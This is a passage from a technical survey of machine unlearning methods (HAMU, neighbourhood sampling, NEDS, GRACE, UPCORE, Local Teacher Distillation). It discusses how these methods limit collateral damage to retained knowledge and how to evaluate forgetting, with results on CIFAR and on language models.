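| Angle between gradients | $q = 0.5$ | $q = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | −0.87 | −0.44 |
| 60° | −0.50 | 0.07 |
| 30° | 0 | 0.56 |
| 10° | 0.34 | 0.81 |

Whether harm is avoidable depends on how much forgetting each step must achieve. Harm is unavoidable at angles below 30° if each step must achieve half the maximum forgetting, but only below about 6° if it must achieve a tenth. If the angle falls below the threshold, a developer can therefore require less forgetting per step and take more steps, as long as the angle doesn't keep shrinking.

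The thresholds also apply only to the average retain loss, so an update can meet both requirements while harming the target's closest neighbours, if gains on other retained examples compensate. A stricter requirement is that the loss on each retained example stays unchanged to first order. The achievable fraction is then the part of $g_f$ orthogonal to the span of all the retain gradients, which can't be larger than the part orthogonal to their mean.

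Chen and colleagues turned the analysis into an algorithm called HAMU, which checks the thresholds at every step and can stop when harm becomes unavoidable. They tested it on CIFAR-10 by replacing part of a one-class forget set with random images from the whole dataset. Average hardness rose almost in proportion to the share of random images, with a correlation of 0.994 over five levels. When 75% of the images were random, only HAMU noticeably improved either objective without harming the other. With a completely random forget set, even HAMU raised the retain loss when it had to meet the forgetting requirement.

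Hardness also grew during unlearning. In a run of 25 passes with half the images random, the gradients became more aligned and progress slowed. The stopping rule took effect around the point where further training began to worsen the results, and in one case slightly later. The delay probably came from the linear approximation, which ignores curvature.

The approximation caused a similar problem in a language model with 7 billion parameters. One version of HAMU requires the retain loss to fall at every step, but the loss rose slightly over the run. With a smaller learning rate, it fell as required.

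In another test on the same model, the retain set contained paraphrases of the facts to forget. Hardness was about 50% higher than without the paraphrases, but HAMU still raised the forget loss and lowered the retain loss. This meets the analysis's criteria for success, but a model that assigns a lower probability to one wording of a fact and a higher probability to its paraphrases may still know the fact.

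## Choosing which knowledge to protect and what replaces the removed answer

Projection and ordinary retain training both depend on which examples a developer chooses to protect, and nobody can train on everything a large model knows. The developer also chooses what the model should output on the forget examples. In the linear models, damage to a retained answer depends on its overlap with the forget data and on how much unlearning changes the outputs on that data. A replacement answer that requires a smaller change should therefore do less harm.

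### Training more often on close neighbours

Xu and colleagues found the largest changes in answers close to the forget set, so they make the model practise those answers more often. Their method, adaptive neighbourhood sampling, ranks the $N$ retained examples by distance from the forget set, closest first. The example at rank $r$ gets the weight

$$w = 1 + \beta\,\max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{r}{\lceil \alpha N\rceil}\right),$$

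and training draws each example with a probability proportional to its weight. Only the closest fraction $\alpha$ gets extra weight, which falls from about $\beta$ for the nearest example to zero at the edge of the neighbourhood.

The settings that Xu and colleagues used change the mixture only moderately. With $\alpha$ at 15% and $\beta = 1$, the closest 15% of examples make up about 21% of the draws. With $\alpha$ at 10% and $\beta = 3$, the closest 10% make up about 22%.

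Neighbourhood sampling is part of a larger method that uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for refusing to state the forgotten facts. Another component flattens the model's predictions where it would name the fact. The table shows the effect on RWKU of adding neighbourhood sampling to the other components, using two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how much of the correct answer the model gives.

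| Model | All forget questions | Adversarial forget questions | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.9 | 74.7 | 87.6 |
| PPO, uniform sampling | 24.0 | 26.8 | 61.6 |
| PPO, neighbourhood sampling | 23.7 | 32.5 | 67.7 |
| GRPO, uniform sampling | 22.1 | 31.5 | 65.3 |
| GRPO, neighbourhood sampling | 22.6 | 34.0 | 71.1 |

The extra practice raised scores on neighbouring facts by about six points and hardly changed overall forgetting. With GRPO, most of that gain offset the drop caused by the flattening component, which had lowered the neighbour score from 70.4 to 65.3. The models still scored 16 to 20 points below the original model on neighbouring facts.

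Dahal and colleagues find neighbours in a knowledge graph instead. For each fact to remove, their method, NEDS, collects facts connected to it and keeps the ten most similar in meaning as anchors. It then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{NPO}} + \lambda \sum_{n} w_n\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y_n\mid x_n)\big].$$

The NPO term lowers the probability of the removed answer. The sum keeps the right answer $y_n$ to each neighbouring question $x_n$ likely, weighting each neighbour by $w_n$.

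On Mistral-7B, NEDS and plain NPO both removed the direct answers almost completely. NEDS, which uses anchors, scored 0.839 on retained facts, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.717 for NPO. On Llama-3-8B, NPO scored higher on retained facts, at 0.938 compared with 0.698 for NEDS, but it removed much less, with a removal score of 0.635 compared with 1.000 for NEDS. The retained facts in this test are more than three links from the removed answer, so the test doesn't measure how well the anchors protect the closest facts.

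Dahal and colleagues also replaced 80% of the anchors with facts about random entities. The retained score stayed about the same (0.894, compared with 0.882 for correct anchors), and they conclude that the method tolerates badly chosen neighbours. But the removal scores were only 0.062 with correct anchors and 0.088 with mostly random ones. By the paper's own definition of this score, the models had forgotten almost nothing, so there was little damage for any anchors to prevent. If the score instead measures how much of the answers remained, the mostly random anchors protected distant facts as well as the correct anchors did.

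### Which retained examples protect best

Questions worded like the forget questions may be more at risk than those closest to them in meaning. Chang and Lee (2025) removed knowledge about particular entities and found that performance fell most on questions with the same sentence structure as the forget questions. Using such questions as the retain set protected performance on them, and it preserved performance on other kinds of question at least as well as other retain sets did. A likely reason is that a forget set full of questions like "Where was X born?" also trains the model to respond differently to that wording, whoever X is.

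*From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) compares neighbouring facts with general Wiki data as the retain set. Using neighbouring facts gave slightly higher scores on neighbouring knowledge with both unlearning methods tested, at 0.584 against 0.564 with one and 0.616 against 0.603 with the other. The forgetting scores differed by less than 0.006.

A mixture may work better than any single kind of neighbour. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) concludes that a diverse range of neighbours gives a better balance between forgetting and retained ability. It also finds that the usual pairing of each forget example with one retain example is inefficient, and that cycling through the data is more stable.

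The amount of general text seems to matter less. *RA$^2$* (2026) reduced a retain set of 500 Wikipedia passages to 25 while keeping the total number of training presentations the same. Accuracy on MMLU barely changed, from 56.6% to 56.0%. One measure of knowledge adjacent to the target rose from 41.8% to 51.8% and another fell from 56.3% to 48.4%, with no steady trend at the sizes in between. Repeating a few general passages can apparently preserve broad ability, but its effect on the facts nearest the target is unclear.

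*GRACE* (Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) chooses retained examples without favouring the nearest. It computes a gradient $g_x$ for each candidate and removes its component along the forget gradient $g_f$, using the same projection as before with the roles swapped. It then groups the candidates by what remains. From each group, it selects a few examples whose gradients together approximate the group's average. Suppose the forget gradient is $(1,0,0)$ and three candidates have gradients $(3,1,0)$, $(-2,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. After projection, the first two are both $(0,1,0)$, so the method treats them as duplicates and would keep one of them along with the third.

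Across two removal targets, two model families and four unlearning methods, this selection preserved more general ability in most settings than baselines that chose the retained examples least similar to the forget set, with similar forgetting. This is compatible with the result from Xu and colleagues, whose baseline was uniform sampling. Choosing varied examples can work better than choosing distant ones, and training more on close examples can work better than sampling uniformly.

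But the projection discards useful information. To first order, gradient ascent harms a retained example in proportion to $g_x\cdot g_f$, which is the part that Bushipaka and colleagues remove before choosing examples. Their selection covers many kinds of knowledge but ignores which examples are most at risk. A natural combination would cover every group and sample its vulnerable examples more often.

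### Selecting the forget set

Developers can also reduce collateral damage by changing which examples they unlearn. *UPCORE* (2025) reports a strong link between this damage and how much the forget set's representations vary. Its method removes outliers, the forget examples that are easy to isolate from the rest, and unlearns only the compact core that remains.

The earlier analysis of random labelling suggests why this could help. Without weight decay, the weights move only within the span of the forget examples. Suppose ten forget examples lie exactly along $(1,0,0)$ and an outlier lies at $(0,1,0)$. A retained example at $(0,1,1)$ overlaps only with the outlier, so in the linear model, leaving out the outlier protects the retained example completely. A retained example at $(1,1,0)$ would still be affected through its first component.

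The method unlearns only the core of the forget set and relies on spillover to remove the outliers, since unlearning the core also damages nearby forget examples. But spillover depends on overlap, and outliers tend to overlap less with the core. A developer who must erase every requested record would therefore need to test the omitted ones separately.

Sometimes there is no complete forget set to prune. Bushipaka and colleagues start from a few examples of the unwanted behaviour and search a larger collection for the data responsible. They average the gradients of the starting examples, shortlist training examples with similar gradients, and then select a small set whose combined gradient points in roughly the same direction as the average. They allow only positive contributions, because an example that counteracts the unwanted behaviour doesn't belong in the forget set. In one test, they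 used ten Harry Potter samples to search for 100 such samples mixed with about 15,000 general instructions.

### Choosing which weights to change

Retained examples can also help determine where in the network unlearning takes place. The unlearning method Deletion by Example Localization scores each weight by $|\theta_j g_j|$, the size of the weight times its gradient on the forget set. It selects the highest-scoring units until they contain 30% of the network's weights, resets those weights to random values, and retrains them on the retain set. A weight can score highly even if it is just as important for retained examples.

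Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, calculate the same score on the retain set and subtract it:

$$s_j = \max\big(s_j^{f} - s_j^{r},\, 0\big).$$

The researchers also tried multiplying the forget score by 3, 5 or 7 before subtracting, and dividing the forget score by the retain score. The experiment removed a random 5,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images. To measure damage near the target, they found each forgotten image's closest retained image of the same class, which gave 4,575 different images. The table shows accuracy relative to a retrained network, in percentage points.

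| Score used to choose weights | Test images | Similar retained images | Forgotten images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set only | −2.58 | −0.31 | −2.70 |
| Difference, 5,000 retained images | −0.64 | −0.04 | −0.56 |
| Difference, all retained images | −1.16 | −0.11 | −1.24 |
| Weighted difference (3), 5,000 retained images | −1.49 | −0.35 | −1.42 |
| Ratio, 5,000 retained images | +1.16 | −0.02 | +3.86 |

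The improvement on similar retained images, from −0.31 to −0.04, amounts to about twelve images. All of them were in the data used to retrain the reset weights, which makes them easy to recover. The forget-only method lost more accuracy on the whole retain set (0.49 points) than on the similar images. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the similar images lie in crowded regions, where many other examples help the network relearn them. The gain of almost two points on new test images is better evidence that the subtraction helps.

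Choosing weights by the ratio of forget score to retain score protected the retained images because it removed too little. Suppose one weight has a forget score of 5 and a retain score of 4, and another has scores of 0.2 and 0.01. Subtracting the retain score from the forget score ranks the first weight higher (1 against 0.19), but dividing ranks the second higher (20 against 1.25), although changing the second weight would hardly affect the forgotten images.

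### Local Teacher Distillation

None of these choices determines what the model should output on the forget examples. Dolgova and Stich showed that random labels can require a much larger change than retraining would produce, and that fine-tuning on retained data doesn't fully repair the result. The ideal labels are the retrained model's predictions, but getting them would require the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid.

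Local Teacher Distillation estimates those predictions with a small network, called the teacher. Dolgova and Stich tested it by deleting half or 90% of the couch images from CIFAR-100:

1. The original network computes a representation of every image. The developer averages those of the forget set and selects the retained images with the highest cosine similarity to this average. The main experiment used 1,000 images.
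2. A small teacher network trains on these neighbours with their correct labels until it classifies 99% of them correctly. It never sees the forgotten images or their labels.
3. The teacher assigns class probabilities to each forgotten image. The method keeps the three largest and rescales them to sum to one, so probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.12 become 0.54, 0.33 and 0.13.
4. The original network trains on the retain set with the correct labels and on the forget set with the teacher's probabilities, called soft labels.

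The final step minimises

$$L = \sum_{(x,y)\in D_r}\mathrm{CE}(y, f_\theta(x)) + \beta\sum_{x\in D_f}\mathrm{CE}(\hat y(x), f_\theta(x)),$$

where CE is the usual classification loss, $\hat y(x)$ holds the teacher's probabilities, and $\beta$ was 2 in the main experiment.

The number of neighbours matters because a teacher given only couches will classify every image as a couch. To choose this number without a retrained model, the developer can take one gradient ascent step on a copy of the network and find the similarity at which its accuracy on retained images begins to fall.

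#### Why a better target does less harm

In the earlier two-weight example, retraining gave a logit of 3.2 on the forget example. Random labelling set the target to 0 instead, which changed the second weight to −5.33 and lowered the logit for a new input from 3.6 to 2.

Suppose a teacher instead estimates a logit of 2.6 for the forget example. The second weight then only has to move to −1 to produce that logit, and the new input keeps a logit of 3.3. The teacher's estimate is wrong by 0.6, but using it as the target removes most of the damage. The examples overlap as much as before, but the target is now closer to what their shared features already produce.

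Two other methods use similar reasoning. *CoUn* (2025) moves the representations of forgotten images into the clusters of retained images they most resemble, since retraining would tend to place them there. This fits the classifier retrained without automobiles, which labelled most of them as trucks. In language models, *RA$^2$* moves the representations of forget text towards nearby representations of retained text, called anchors. Replacing the nearest anchors with a weighted average of all of them raised accuracy on the hazardous WMDP questions from 29.4% to 47.1%, undoing most of the removal. Reducing the number of available anchors from 5,000 to 512 lowered one measure of adjacent knowledge from 41.8% to 37.0%, but changed MMLU by only a point.

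#### Results on CIFAR-100

The table gives accuracy on couch images, averaged over five runs.

| Couches deleted | Method | Retained couches | Deleted couches | New couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Retraining | 99.7% | 47.4% | 49.6% |
| 50% | Random labels | 88.2% | 73.2% | 50.2% |
| 50% | Fine-tuning only | 95.2% | 79.0% | 58.6% |
| 50% | Local teacher | 97.4% | 53.4% | 43.0% |
| 90% | Retraining | 98.8% | 17.2% | 17.8% |
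| 90% | Random labels | 68.0% | 46.4% | 26.0% |
| 90% | Fine-tuning only | 92.0% | 60.2% | 39.6% |
| 90% | Local teacher | 75.6% | 11.4% | 9.4% |

With half the couches deleted, the local teacher came closest to retraining on both retained and deleted couches. It did worse on new couches, where random labels matched retraining almost exactly. With 90% deleted, it removed too much, and its accuracy fell below the retrained model's on all three groups, including a 23-point loss on retained couches. Fine-tuning alone recognised far more of the retained couches, but also most of the deleted ones.

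Dolgova and Stich also compare each method with retraining by averaging the gap over four measures: accuracy on the retain, forget and test sets, and the result of a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether an image was in the training data. With half the couches deleted, the average gap was 2.4 points for the local teacher and 6.6 for the next-best method, influence unlearning, which estimates the effect of deletion from the curvature of the loss. With 90% deleted, the gaps were similar, at 2.7 for the local teacher and 2.9 for influence unlearning, but the model produced by influence unlearning recognised only 17.6% of the retained couches, 58 points fewer than with the local teacher. The average barely reflected this damage because couches are such a small part of the data.

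The method took 227 seconds, compared with 154 for random labelling and 1,559 for retraining. Dolgova and Stich report the same general pattern for five other classes and for a different type of network trained on photographs of house numbers.

#### What makes a good teacher

Training the teacher on random or distant images made the student forget too much. With half the couches deleted, the student's accuracy on deleted couches fell to 20.0% with random images and 15.9% with the most distant ones, compared with 47.4% for the retrained model. Accuracy on new couches was about five points lower than with a local teacher. Accuracy on retained couches hardly changed, probably because the student trained on them directly.

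This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of closeness. Only 250 of the 49,750 retained images were couches, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about five. The teacher trained on random images recognised just 0.3% of the deleted couches, possibly because its training sample contained so few couches. A sample of distant images with the same number of couches would be a fairer control.

Nearby images alone are also not enough to make the student forget. When Dolgova and Stich built the soft labels from the labels of the 1,000 nearest images, without a teacher, the student still recognised 67.1% of deleted couches, and 83.3% with 500 neighbours. The trained teacher seems to learn how the class varies within the neighbourhood, which a count of labels can't capture.

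The teacher must also learn its own features. One version reused the original network's frozen features and trained only a small classifier on them. That teacher recognised 98.5% of the deleted couches without having trained on them, and the student then recognised 99.4%. The original network had learned its features from data that included the deleted images, so the teacher passed on the information it was supposed to help remove. A large teacher that learned its own features did no better than a small one.

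### When protected knowledge reveals the target

A local teacher is meant to reproduce what a model would infer from the retained data. This is the right goal when a person asks for a record to be deleted, since retraining without the record would leave the same inference possible. But it is the wrong goal when the inference itself is dangerous, because a model that retains all the knowledge related to a hazardous fact may be able to work the fact out, even if it no longer answers the direct question.

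Xu and colleagues' results show this risk. When they added neighbourhood sampling, the score on direct forget questions, where lower is better, fell from 17.7 to 13.5 with PPO and from 14.0 to 11.2 with GRPO. But the score on adversarial questions, which ask for the same facts indirectly, rose by 5.7 points with PPO and 2.5 with GRPO. A test with only direct questions would have shown better forgetting in both cases.

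GONE reports a similar gap on reversed questions. On Mistral-7B, both NEDS and plain NPO removed nearly every direct answer, but the removal score on reversed questions was only 0.562 with NEDS, compared with 0.730 with NPO. The anchors may have left a way to recover the removed fact. The difference could also come from the learning rate, which was five times higher for NPO.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* finds that later fine-tuning on harmless data can bring removed content back, and that similar sentence structure drives this recovery more than a shared topic does. It attributes this to similarly structured data having representations and gradients close to those of the forgotten content. The same similarity can let unlearning damage retained knowledge. Training on similarly worded questions is therefore useful for protecting that knowledge, but it can also undo the unlearning.

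A fair evaluation must test for the removed knowledge with paraphrased, reversed, multi-step and adversarial questions, and test again after ordinary training on harmless related material. For deletion, the results should match those of a model retrained without the deleted data. If the aim is instead to remove a dangerous capability, the evaluation must also check whether the model can still infer the removed knowledge from what it kept.

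Questions that test retained knowledge must be new to the model and range from topics close to the target to distant ones. Peleg and colleagues trained models on an existing dataset whose own evaluation tests retention on the training questions. On that evaluation, the models appeared to forget and retain well. A broader test, which included close and distant topics as well as questions that shared only the wording of the forget questions, showed weaker forgetting and substantial damage to knowledge the models should have kept.

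Testing retained and forgotten knowledge separately can miss failures that appear when a question combines them. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024) describes replacing a wrong option in multiple-choice questions about retained knowledge with a term from the forget set. The right answer stayed the same, but the unlearned models' accuracy could collapse, and it fell further than it would have without unlearning.
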